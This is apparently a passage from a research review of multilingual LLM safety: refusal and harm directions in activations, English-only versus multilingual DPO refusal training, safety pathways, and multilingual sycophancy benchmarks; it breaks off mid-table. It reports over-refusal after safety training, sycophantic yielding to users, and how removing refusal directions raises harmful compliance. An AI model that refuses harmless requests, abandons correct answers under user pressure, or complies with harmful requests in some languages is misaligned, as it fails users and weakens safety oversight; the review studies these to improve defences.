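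The directions were less universal than before. The Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one, and removing it weakened refusal in English too. At the layer Ivanova used for the main comparison, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. Removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance with harmful prompts in Belarusian from 24.7% to 43.9%, barely changed it in English, and lowered it in Bashkir and Tajik. The Bashkir direction resembled the English one more closely in later layers, and the Tajik direction did so in earlier layers. Measuring at one fixed layer could therefore miss a signal present in other layers.

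Several features of the design make the failures look larger or harder to interpret. Compliance here means anything other than a refusal, so it includes useless replies. Ivanova also gives an attack success rate for Belarusian, which was about 16%, compared with 24.7% compliance. Ivanova checked the machine-translated prompts using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, which are related to the three test languages, and was least confident about Bashkir. If a translation lost a prompt's harmful meaning, the model had no harm to recognise. A direction computed in a language where the model hardly ever refuses may also be mostly noise.

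### How much of the English signal remains

In a study of four African languages, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used better prompts. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of an English set of harmful questions, then wrote a localized version of each. For every language, the researchers subtracted the average activation of safe prompts from that of harmful ones, which gives a vector r, and compared it with the English vector:

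retained component = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100

The result is the percentage of the English signal that remains for harmful prompts in the other language. The table gives these percentages for the translated prompts.

| Language | Mistral (%) | Llama (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
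| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Every figure is below 10% except the one for Swahili in Llama. Localizing the prompts changed the figures by at most about three percentage points, so cultural content explains little of the loss.

This is partly another difference in measurement. The retained component compares the size of the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores in the two languages, while AUC depends only on how the scores are ordered. In the invented example, the gap is 4 in the low-resource language and 6 in English, so the retained component is 67%, even though AUC is 0.97 and the model refuses only 37% of harmful prompts.

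But the measures are connected, so they can differ only so much. If the language in the example retained 10% of the English gap and the spread of scores stayed the same, its AUC would be about 0.61. A negative figure means that harmful prompts score lower on average than safe ones. Six of the twelve figures in the table are negative, including two for Amharic and two for Swahili. These four conflict with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found AUC values far above chance for both languages.

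The designs differ in ways that could explain it. Oppong and colleagues compared each language with English alone and report these figures for one fixed layer in every model. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the layer for each model where the direction most affected refusal. Ivanova's results show how much the choice of layer can matter. Oppong and colleagues also used questions as prompts, while Aziz and colleagues mostly used instructions. Llama and Qwen split Amharic into many small pieces, which Oppong and colleagues acknowledge could distort the activations before any safety behaviour begins. Nobody has run both analyses on the same set of prompts.

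Oppong and colleagues did not alter any activations, so their evidence is correlational. They suggest that models encode the harmful concepts but fail to route them to refusal, citing the nearly identical vectors they got from translated and localized prompts. That similarity is weak support, because they subtracted the same safe prompts in both cases and the two versions share most of their content. A fluent Swahili reply in which Mistral complied with a harmful request is better evidence. It shows that the model had enough Swahili to follow the request, though not that it registered the harm.

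### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A model could recognise harm equally well in two languages and refuse in only one if it represents harm and refusal separately. Evidence from English suggests that models do. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the user's instruction group prompts by harmfulness, while activations just before the reply group them by whether the model refuses. The two groupings did not always correlate strongly. *HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity between the harm and refusal directions varies with depth in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and that in Llama it is lowest in the late layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures harm information, evidence of refusal and changes in that evidence separately.

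This complicates the earlier comparisons, because a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts may reflect both harm recognition and refusal. In high-resource languages, the models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused 87.9% of harmful prompts and 1.1% of harmless ones, so grouping prompts by harmfulness was nearly the same as grouping them by whether they were refused. Wang and colleagues increased this overlap by discarding harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse, and they describe their analysis as covering what happens after the model identifies harm. Weak separation along a refusal direction might therefore mean that a model failed to refuse, and be little evidence of whether it recognised the harm.

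Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, measured harmfulness and refusal separately in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and Indian languages, using 100 harmful prompts, each matched with a harmless one. The matching makes this a more demanding comparison than AdvBench against Alpaca. They computed one direction in the model's activations from the harmful and harmless prompts, and another from replies in which the model refused and replies in which it complied.

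In the middle of the network, the harm directions for different languages were close to parallel. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular. The activations differed most between refusing and complying in the late layers, well after the harm signal appeared.

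To test whether the harm signal affects refusal, Kompella and Mahajan strengthened it throughout the model's reply. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. In a second test, they left the harm signal alone and weakened a late component that works against refusal. The model then refused 54% of the harmful requests it had answered before, which shows that it could refuse these requests without getting better at recognizing harm.

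Kompella and Mahajan also compared which parts of Sarvam-30B are most closely related to harm in English and in Indian languages. The model sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. For each language, they listed the experts whose use was most closely related to harm. They then compared the English list with each Indian-language list by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.43 in the middle of the network and 0.03 at the end, about what chance would produce. So the model may detect harm in a shared way and then produce refusals through experts that are largely specific to each language. They found the same pattern in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 7% of harmful prompts in English and 28% on average in the Indian languages.

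Their measurements don't fully support their conclusion that the gap is not a failure to detect harm. The English harm signal was longer than the others, at 37.4 compared with 22 to 25, and classifiers detected harm about seven percentage points more accurately in English. Putting these lengths and the cosine of 0.90 into Oppong and colleagues' formula gives a retained component of roughly 53% to 60%. That is far more than the African languages kept, but the loss is still substantial.

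Sarvam-30B is also a favourable case for shared recognition because its developer built it for these languages. It writes its private reasoning almost entirely in Latin letters, even when it answers in Tamil or Hindi, so it may in effect translate a request into English before deciding how to respond. A 7-billion-parameter model given a prompt in Bashkir probably wouldn't do the same.

The evidence for recognition without refusal is strongest where a model knows the language fairly well, as with Sarvam-30B in Hindi or Gemma in Swahili. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili prompts before recalibration and 96.7% after. The evidence is weakest for languages such as Bashkir and Tajik, where the activations for harmful and harmless prompts hardly separate. All of these measurements require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for the closed models that most people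 use. The models tested are all open, and the largest has about 30 billion parameters.

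## Training experiments on transfer from English

Measurements of activations suggest that a model can often recognise harm in a language in which it fails to refuse, but they don't show how much adding English safety examples helps in Swahili, or whether the examples have to be in Swahili. Researchers can test this directly by training copies of a model on examples in different languages and comparing them. They did this for toxic text in 2024 and for refusal in 2026, with results that seem at first to conflict.

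### Direct preference optimization

Both experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO uses preference data, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does, but needs no separate reward model. For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani built RefusEU, a dataset of preference pairs suitable for DPO. In one pair, the prompt is a question in Slovenian about filing a false insurance claim. The better reply declines and explains why, and the worse one begins to describe ways of doing it.

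For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(b) / π₀(b)) − log(π(w) / π₀(w))])

Here π(b) and π(w) are the probabilities that the model gives the better and the worse reply to the prompt. π₀ stands for the same probabilities in a frozen copy of the model made before training. The function σ again converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and a higher β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

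At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so the bracketed term is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the refusal by 2 and lowers that of the compliant reply by 3, the bracketed term becomes 5 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47.

The loss depends only on the pairs. If they are all in English, any change in the model's Slovenian replies has to come through weights that it uses for both languages.

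### English pairs and toxic text

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) applied DPO to six models that are now old. They used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then tested the models in 17 languages with prompts meant to draw out toxic text. Each model continued every prompt 25 times, and an automated classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The table shows the average chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

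| Model | Before (%) | After English-only DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The larger models improved less, but size may not be the reason. Li and colleagues trained all the weights of the two smallest models but less than 2% of the weights of the others. When they used the same partial training on the small BLOOM model, it also stayed more toxic than it did with full training.

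In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages, such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues found that a sentence-retrieval test partly predicted these differences. They took 200 toxic sentences in one language and counted how often the model's internal representation of each was closest to that of its English translation. Languages with higher retrieval accuracy had larger percentage reductions in toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73 for mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 for three other models.

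Retrieval accuracy therefore accounts for roughly 35% to 61% of the variation between languages. A developer could measure it with few resources before any training. But with so few languages, it is hard to separate retrieval accuracy from other explanations. The languages that did best are also related to English and use Latin letters, and the four that did worst had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

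The researchers also found that English training transferred because it suppressed neurons that the languages share. Using English prompts, they identified 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons (small units that each respond to some pattern in the input) that contributed to toxic text. Many of these made related toxic words more likely in several languages. Reducing these neurons' activity lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After DPO, the neurons responded less to toxic prompts in every language.

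After training, the continuations were less predictable to another language model, a rough sign of lower fluency. But a polite continuation of an abusive prompt is bound to be somewhat surprising. Scores on general tests hardly changed, though Li and colleagues ran those tests on only one model, in four languages. The toxicity experiment covers no low-resource languages because the classifier doesn't support them.

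### English pairs and refusal

RefusEU covers twelve European languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. The six low-resource languages are all national languages in the European Union, with far more available text than Zulu or Guarani.

The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction had already been removed, so the models answered most harmful requests. They then trained them with DPO on different mixes of languages and tested each model on 1,400 harmful requests per language. Two automated safety classifiers graded the replies, and GPT-4o-mini settled disagreements. The table gives average attack success rates.

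| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource (%) | 8B, low-resource (%) | 70B, high-resource (%) | 70B, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

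Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough, and their results for the 70B model support this. After English-only training, that model still gave harmful answers to 19.80% of the Slovenian requests and 13.54% of the Slovak ones, compared with 1.47% and 0.71% after training in all twelve languages. The results for the 8B model do not support the conclusion, because its average rate of harmful answers was lower after English-only training than after training in all twelve languages. This also contradicts the paper's statement that training in all twelve languages worked best for both models.

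Even for the 70B model, the comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of quantity, because the full mix had twelve times as many pairs as the English set. Nobody trained the model on an equal number of English pairs (34,668). There is a hint that language itself matters, since training on 17,334 pairs in the six high-resource languages still left a rate of 11.14% in Slovenian.

In a further experiment, Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model on each language separately, using the same number of pairs each time. English was the best language to train on, with an average rate of 2.5% across all twelve test languages, followed by French at 3.5%. Latvian was the worst, at 20.8%. English pairs worked better than Latvian pairs even on Latvian requests, where the rate was 6.16% after training on English and 8.07% after training on Latvian. They also worked better than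 native-language pairs in Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian.

After English-only training, the small model refused well, but it often did so in English when asked in languages such as Latvian or Slovak, which weakens the evidence for transfer. The share of its replies in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model replied in the user's language almost every time, and it failed more often. The small model may have refused well partly because it switched to English, where its training applied directly. Krasnodębska and colleagues do observe that forcing small models to answer in the user's language can make them less safe.

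The training barely affected general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions, the 8B model's average was 52.35 before DPO and between 52.04 and 52.36 afterwards, and the 70B model's average fell from 72.97 to 72.73 at the lowest. The training did more harm on ordinary writing tasks, where the 8B model's replies became less fluent and less accurate, mostly in the low-resource languages. The 70B model's replies also became less accurate in those languages.

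### How far the two results conflict

The results conflict less than the two papers' conclusions do. English-only DPO cut the 70B model's attack success rate in the low-resource group by 87%. In the earlier toxicity experiment, the corresponding reductions ranged from 59% for Aya-23 to 92% for mGPT. The measures differ, since the toxicity experiment counted even one toxic continuation in 25 against a model, but refusal doesn't seem to transfer clearly worse than toxicity reduction.

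Krasnodębska and colleagues call 9.06% a failure because multilingual training can reach 0.77%. Li and colleagues trained only in English, so they had no such figure for comparison. Training on Korean or Hindi pairs might have reduced toxicity in those languages much further.

There is still good reason to expect training against toxicity to transfer more easily than training to refuse. A model can avoid toxic words whatever the prompt is, but to refuse well it has to recognise harmful requests, even in a language it reads poorly.

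RefusEU does not really test recognition, because every prompt in it is harmful and every better reply is a refusal. A model can therefore reduce the loss by refusing more requests of any kind. A researcher reviewed 100 pairs per language in English translation and judged the rejected reply dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 57 of the German ones. The other 43 German pairs would encourage over-refusal, since they reward refusing over a reply that the reviewer did not consider clearly dangerous. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test whether the trained models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

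Neuwinger and colleagues, who built the MSafeTemp prompts, tested a published version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on RefusEU. On MultiJail, its attack success rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was 0.0%, compared with 4.3% for the ordinary Llama. This is the only result for RefusEU training in languages with so little text. The safety training may have transferred extremely well, or the model may be refusing nearly everything.

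The starting point also favoured transfer, because the original Llama models had already had safety training. Removing the refusal direction may leave much of what they learned about harm in place, so training on English pairs may have restored a refusal response that was already connected to several languages. A model without earlier safety training might gain less from the same pairs.

Model size doesn't clearly explain the results either. The toxicity experiment confounds size with training method, and in RefusEU the larger model did worse than the smaller one when trained on English alone but better when trained on all twelve languages. Neither experiment included a language with as little available text as Yoruba.

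Avoiding manipulation is like avoiding toxicity in that both concern what the model writes. But the mechanism that Li and colleagues found gives less reason for optimism about transfer from English. The 36 neurons they identified mostly promote recognisably toxic or hostile words, while a false deadline or an appeal to guilt can consist entirely of ordinary words.

### Reward models trained on English preferences

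A developer with only English preference data can also train a reward model on that data and use it to score replies in another language. The assistant is then trained on its own replies in that language, whereas English-only DPO trains it only on English replies. Li and colleagues cite *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that this works for summarisation.

Summarisation is a favourable case for transfer, because the grader can compare the summary with the source text and doesn't have to judge whether a request is dangerous. Results on summarisation are therefore weak evidence about refusal. Transfer seems to depend on the task. Li and colleagues also describe a contrary result, in which preference training on mostly English data made models worse at answering questions in other languages.

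*MPO* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to safety, using rewards in one high-resource language to guide safety training in others. It needs training data in each target language, so it does not test transfer from English alone. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Bridges Safety?* that MPO cut the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail from 34.9% to 6.2%, averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public version of the same model trained with MPO and found no benefit, with a rate of 3.9% across the nine languages other than English, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary model.

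Much of this disagreement probably comes from the judges. On the English MultiJail prompts, where the choice of languages can't matter, Miao and colleagues report a rate of 14.6% for the ordinary Llama with GPT-4o as the judge, while Neuwinger and colleagues report 1.6% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard. With a baseline of 3.3%, there is little room to improve. Rates from the two studies can't be compared directly, and even a large reduction in one may not show up in the other.

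### Training in 44 languages and testing in 16 more

Neuwinger and colleagues also used MSafeTemp as training data, in English and 43 other languages. They first trained models on refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones, mixed with a much larger amount of general instruction data. They then ran DPO on pairs of the model's own replies.

The harmless prompts make this a better test of refusal than RefusEU. For one of the models, Apertus-8B, 91% of the DPO pairs came from harmless prompts, so DPO mainly taught it when not to refuse. The harmful test requests also came from HarmBench, a different source than the training requests. The table shows average results before training and after both stages. Attack success covers languages other than English.

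| Model | Attack success, before (%) | After (%) | English over-refusal, before (%) | After (%) | Other over-refusal, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 | 1.3 | 33.0 | 7.7 | 23.2 | 6.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

Both versions of Apertus improved on every measure, so they must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Olmo's attack success rate outside English fell by almost 19 percentage points, but its over-refusal rose by 17, which suggests that it mostly learned to refuse more. After the first stage alone, its over-refusal outside English was even higher, at 28.4%.

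Llama has good results in the table, but its over-refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate test of harmless prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues think that about a fifth of those prompts deserve a refusal, which would explain some of the final rate but not the rise. Llama's score on a set of school-level mathematics problems also fell, from 84.0% to 68.5%. This is a much larger drop than the RefusEU models had on their knowledge test, perhaps because the first stage changed the models more than DPO did.

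Two other automated judges regraded a sample of replies from Apertus and Llama. Their grades for individual replies often differed from the main judge's, but also showed that training reduced harmful answers. For Llama on HarmBench, the estimated reduction ranged from 10.7 to 17.0 percentage points, depending on the judge.

HarmBench covers 16 languages that are not in MSafeTemp's training data. The next table compares them with the 43 non-English languages that the models trained on, and lists Hausa and Zulu separately. Each cell shows the attack success rate before and after training.

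| Model | 43 trained languages (%) | 16 held-out languages (%) | Hausa, held out (%) | Zulu, held out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 11.1 → 6.9 | 12.4 → 9.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 19.4 → 6.0 | 16.7 → 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 26.9 → 6.4 |

On average, the models did nearly as well in the held-out languages as in the trained ones. Neuwinger and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models learned something more general than refusal in 44 separate languages. Many of the held-out languages have close relatives in the training data (Croatian and Serbian for Bosnian, Hindi for Urdu). But Basque has no known relatives, and Apertus's rate in Basque still fell from 13.7% to 1.7%.

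The exceptions are two held-out African languages, Zulu and Hausa. Apertus improved only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, while its average for the other 14 held-out languages was 1.4%. In Yoruba and Swahili, which were in the training data, it improved from 26.7% to 1.2% and from 13.9% to 1.4%. For this model at least, training examples in the language itself seem to matter most where text is scarce.

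After training, Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% instead of falling, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. The original rate may have been low because the model's Amharic was poor, as may also be the case for the larger Olmo. If so, the training may have improved the smaller model's Amharic more than its refusals, but Neuwinger and colleagues did not test this.

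Training on a broad mix of 44 languages protected many languages outside the mix, but the protection was weaker in some of the languages that need it most. These results don't show what training on English alone could achieve.

### Training only the shared pathways

Li and colleagues attributed transfer to neurons that respond in many languages. Miao and colleagues looked for a similar mechanism behind refusal. In three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, they located neurons that contributed to refusals but not to ordinary replies. They then linked such neurons in neighbouring layers if the two were active together or if changing the earlier one changed the later one. They call the resulting network a safety pathway, and the part that a language has in common with English a shared pathway.

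To test whether the pathways matter, they replaced the activations along them with average values from harmless prompts. With the shared pathways disabled, the attack success rate on translated AdvBench requests rose from 31.4% to 52.7% for Llama and from 32.5% to 91.7% for Qwen3. Disabling random sets of the same size changed almost nothing. So the models use some of the same components to refuse in different languages. Oddly, disabling Qwen3's full pathways, which contain the shared ones, raised its rate less, to 82.7%.

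Miao and colleagues then trained only the weights on the English pathway, less than 1% of each model, using safe replies in English and translations of them. They also give a formula for how one small training step changes the loss in another language:

ΔL ≈ −η × (g_L · g_E + α‖g_L‖²)

η is the size of the step, and g_E and g_L are the gradients for English and the other language, which describe how their losses respond to changes in the shared weights. α is the weight given to training examples in the other language. The formula holds only for small steps, and it assumes that weights outside a language's own pathway hardly affect its refusals.

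If the training data is all in English, α is 0 and only the first term remains. The other language then improves only as far as its gradient agrees with the English one. If the two gradients are perpendicular, English training has no effect on the other language, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes that language worse. English-only training can therefore work well in one language and poorly in another, even in the same model. The second term can't be negative, so examples in the language itself always push its loss down.

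Their own comparison of English-only and mixed training fits the formula. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Model and training data | Translated AdvBench (%) | MultiJail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, English only | 1.16 | 3.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English and other languages | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, English only | 5.88 | 23.39 |
| Qwen3-8B, English and other languages | 1.82 | 8.29 |

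Gemma's rates before training were 3.80% and 12.32%, so training on English alone gave it most of the benefit. Training on English alone did not help Qwen3 on MultiJail, where its rate afterwards was 23.39%. The paper lists Qwen3's original rates as 22.79% on AdvBench and 15.17% on MultiJail. Another table in the paper suggests these two figures may be swapped, but 23.39% is higher than both.

The training data included nine languages besides English, among them Swahili, Bengali, Nepali and Afrikaans. Miao and colleagues call all nine "non-high-resource", a label that also covers Italian and Chinese, and they report only averages for the English-only results. These averages are still the closest thing to a direct test of English-only refusal training in low-resource languages.

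In another experiment, the researchers left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data and tested the model in that language. Across Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali, the average rate on MultiJail fell from 10.10% to 3.87%. The rate for Nepali fell from 13.65% to 2.86%, while the rate for Bengali fell less, from 13.02% to 7.30%. The exact sizes of these drops are doubtful, because elsewhere the paper reports a rate of 20.32% for the untrained Gemma on the same Bengali prompts. Like the MSafeTemp results, these show transfer from several languages, because the training data still included English and eight other languages.

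It is less clear that the method works because training is restricted to the pathway. When Miao and colleagues trained a random set of Llama's weights of the same size, its average rate on MultiJail fell from 31.91% to 8.96%, compared with 4.97% when they trained the pathway. Most of the benefit for Llama therefore came from the training examples. The choice of weights mattered much more for Qwen3, whose rate was 26.94% with the random set and 8.29% with the pathway.

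Miao and colleagues report little over-refusal after training. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals fell slightly for Gemma and Llama and rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. But XSTest is in English, so it doesn't measure over-refusal in other languages. After MSafeTemp training, Olmo's over-refusal stayed flat in English but rose sevenfold in other languages.

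## Sycophancy measured across languages

Sycophancy means agreeing with or yielding to the user regardless of what is correct. It is more comparable to manipulation than refusal is, because it also occurs in ordinary conversations. Six studies from 2026 compare it across languages.

### How sycophancy resembles manipulation and differs from it

Suppose the user with the photo-storage subscription writes that the paid plan is obviously the sensible choice. A sycophantic model agrees, even though the free plan would hold all the pictures. As with manipulation, there is no harmful request for the model to refuse.

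Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, note that researchers widely attribute sycophancy to training on human feedback, which can reward agreement over truth. If developers correct for this mostly in English, the correction has to carry over to other languages, as would training that teaches models not to manipulate users.

In sycophancy, the user's opinion changes what the model writes, whereas in manipulation, the model's reply influences the user by bypassing their reasoning. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot can pressure a reluctant user into renewing a subscription without agreeing with anything they wrote, or agree with a false claim without applying pressure.

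Flattery can be part of both sycophancy and manipulation. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which drew on 877 people's ratings of chatbot conversations, divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Obsequious praise could also be a manipulative cue. But the multilingual studies mostly measure agreement and changed answers, so they cover the part of sycophancy that has less in common with manipulation.

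### Fixed replies in 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested six open models in 38 languages on 33 topics, ranging from diets and entertainment to politics and illegal activities. In each prompt, a user states an opinion and invites the model to agree. The researchers paired every prompt with two fixed replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or declining, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. The models did not write the replies, so clumsy grammar in a language like Lao could not affect the result.

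A reply y consists of N tokens, t₁ to t_N. Its score after the prompt x is

S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The score is the average log-probability of a reply's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means the reply was more predictable to the model. Dividing by N, the number of tokens, keeps longer replies from scoring lower merely because of their length. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scores higher.

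Shah and colleagues put 19 languages in a high-resource tier, 14 in a low-resource tier, and five (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) in a "zero-shot" tier. They describe these five as virtually absent from instruction tuning (training on example requests and replies). They cite Joshi and colleagues' classification but don't follow it closely. They put Indonesian and Hebrew in the high-resource tier and Bengali in the low-resource tier, although Joshi and colleagues put all three in the same class.

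| Model | High-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) | Zero-shot (%) | Gap between high-resource and zero-shot (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 18.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 | 18.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 | 29.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 | 13.1 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 | 36.4 |

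All six models chose the agreeing reply more often in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. In the low-resource tier, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M were exceptions, with rates within about a point of their high-resource rates. Eleven of the 14 languages in that tier are South Asian, and Shah and colleagues credit the result to training and vocabularies designed for such languages. In the zero-shot tier, however, Sarvam-M had the largest gap of the six models. Shah and colleagues conclude that whether a model's training covered a language matters more than the model's size.

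The gaps were similar for dangerous and neutral topics. For Qwen, the gap was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and drug use, and 18.2 points on neutral ones. Shah and colleagues take this to mean that safety training gives no extra protection where it is most needed.

Differences between tiers could partly be differences between translators, because one translation system, NLLB, produced the text for 11 of the 14 low-resource languages and none of the high-resource ones. Two bilingual volunteers per language checked samples of the translations, and their ratings matched 90.2% of the time. That figure measures how often the volunteers agreed, not how many translations they approved.

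### Tokenizer fertility and the score itself

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and its fertility in a language is the average number of tokens it produces per word. An English word might be a single token while its Khmer equivalent is eight. Shah and colleagues report that sycophancy rises with fertility in the general-purpose models, but that this correlation does not hold in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. They argue that splitting words into fragments makes the model worse at processing their meaning, so it defaults to agreeing.

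This evidence is a correlation, although the paper calls it causal. Languages whose words are split into more tokens also tend to have less training text of every kind. A causal test would require training the same model twice on the same text with different tokenizers. The paper's word count is also unreliable for some languages because it treats anything between two spaces as a word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't regularly put spaces between words, which inflates their fertility (the average number of tokens per word).

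Shah and colleagues also found that language family and script helped predict sycophancy. For Mistral, tier alone explained 67% of the variation, while tier, family and script together explained 88%. But 13 of the 38 languages in the study don't share a script with any of the others. If the regression had a separate term for each script, it could fit those 13 languages almost perfectly, whatever their rates of sycophancy were.

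The way replies are scored could also produce part of the effect. Suppose that a model finds two replies exactly as probable in Khmer as in English, and only the splitting changes:

| | Total log-probability | Tokens | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, agreeing reply | −40 | 20 | −2.00 |
| English, disagreeing reply | −36 | 20 | −1.80 |
| Khmer, agreeing reply | −40 | 100 | −0.40 |
| Khmer, disagreeing reply | −36 | 80 | −0.45 |

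These numbers are invented. The disagreeing reply scores higher in English, but the agreeing reply scores higher in Khmer because the same total is spread over more tokens. If both Khmer replies had 100 tokens, the disagreeing one would still score higher, so high fertility can change the result only when one reply is split more finely than the other.

There is no obvious reason why the agreeing reply should usually split more finely, so these reversals would probably go both ways and act as noise. But noise would still raise the rates. If r is a model's true sycophancy rate and noise reverses a share e of its choices, the measured rate is

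r + e × (1 − 2r)

which moves towards 50%. A model that understood nothing and picked at random would score 50%. Random reversals of about 40% of choices would turn Qwen's 26.3% into 45.2% with no change in how readily it agrees. Llama's rise would need about 21% and Gemma's about 27%. Poor comprehension could cause such reversals as well as uneven splitting.

Noise of this kind can't push a rate past 50%, so it doesn't fully explain the zero-shot rates of Aya, Mistral and Sarvam-M, which are between 55% and 57%. Shah and colleagues also mention rates above 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Something must favour the agreeing replies there, and it could be sycophancy or repetition. In the three English examples they publish, the agreeing reply begins with "Yes" and echoes the user's opinion more closely than the other reply. A model that can barely process Khmer can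 still assign high probability to repeated strings of characters.

Noise or repetition could explain the similar gaps for dangerous and harmless topics as well as a general failure of safety training could. The exceptions don't show which explanation is right, because a model trained on Hindi and Tamil would both score replies in those languages more accurately and behave better in them. Scoring the same two replies after a prompt with the opposite opinion would help distinguish the explanations, but Shah and colleagues report no such test.

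### Knowing the answer and yielding anyway

A model that yields may be abandoning a correct answer, or it may never have had a good one. Better ability in the language could fix the second problem without fixing the first. To separate these cases, Pokharel and Agrawal used multiple-choice questions with known answers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. In each language, they used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 100 from Global MMLU.

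Each model first answered without pressure. The researchers then challenged every answer in four ways: saying it was wrong, claiming that most people disagreed, expressing doubt, and adding that it would mean a lot to the user if the model reconsidered. None of the challenges suggested a different answer. The table shows how often each outcome occurred on TruthfulQA across all six languages.

| Answer without pressure | Answer under pressure | Pokharel and Agrawal's name | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) |
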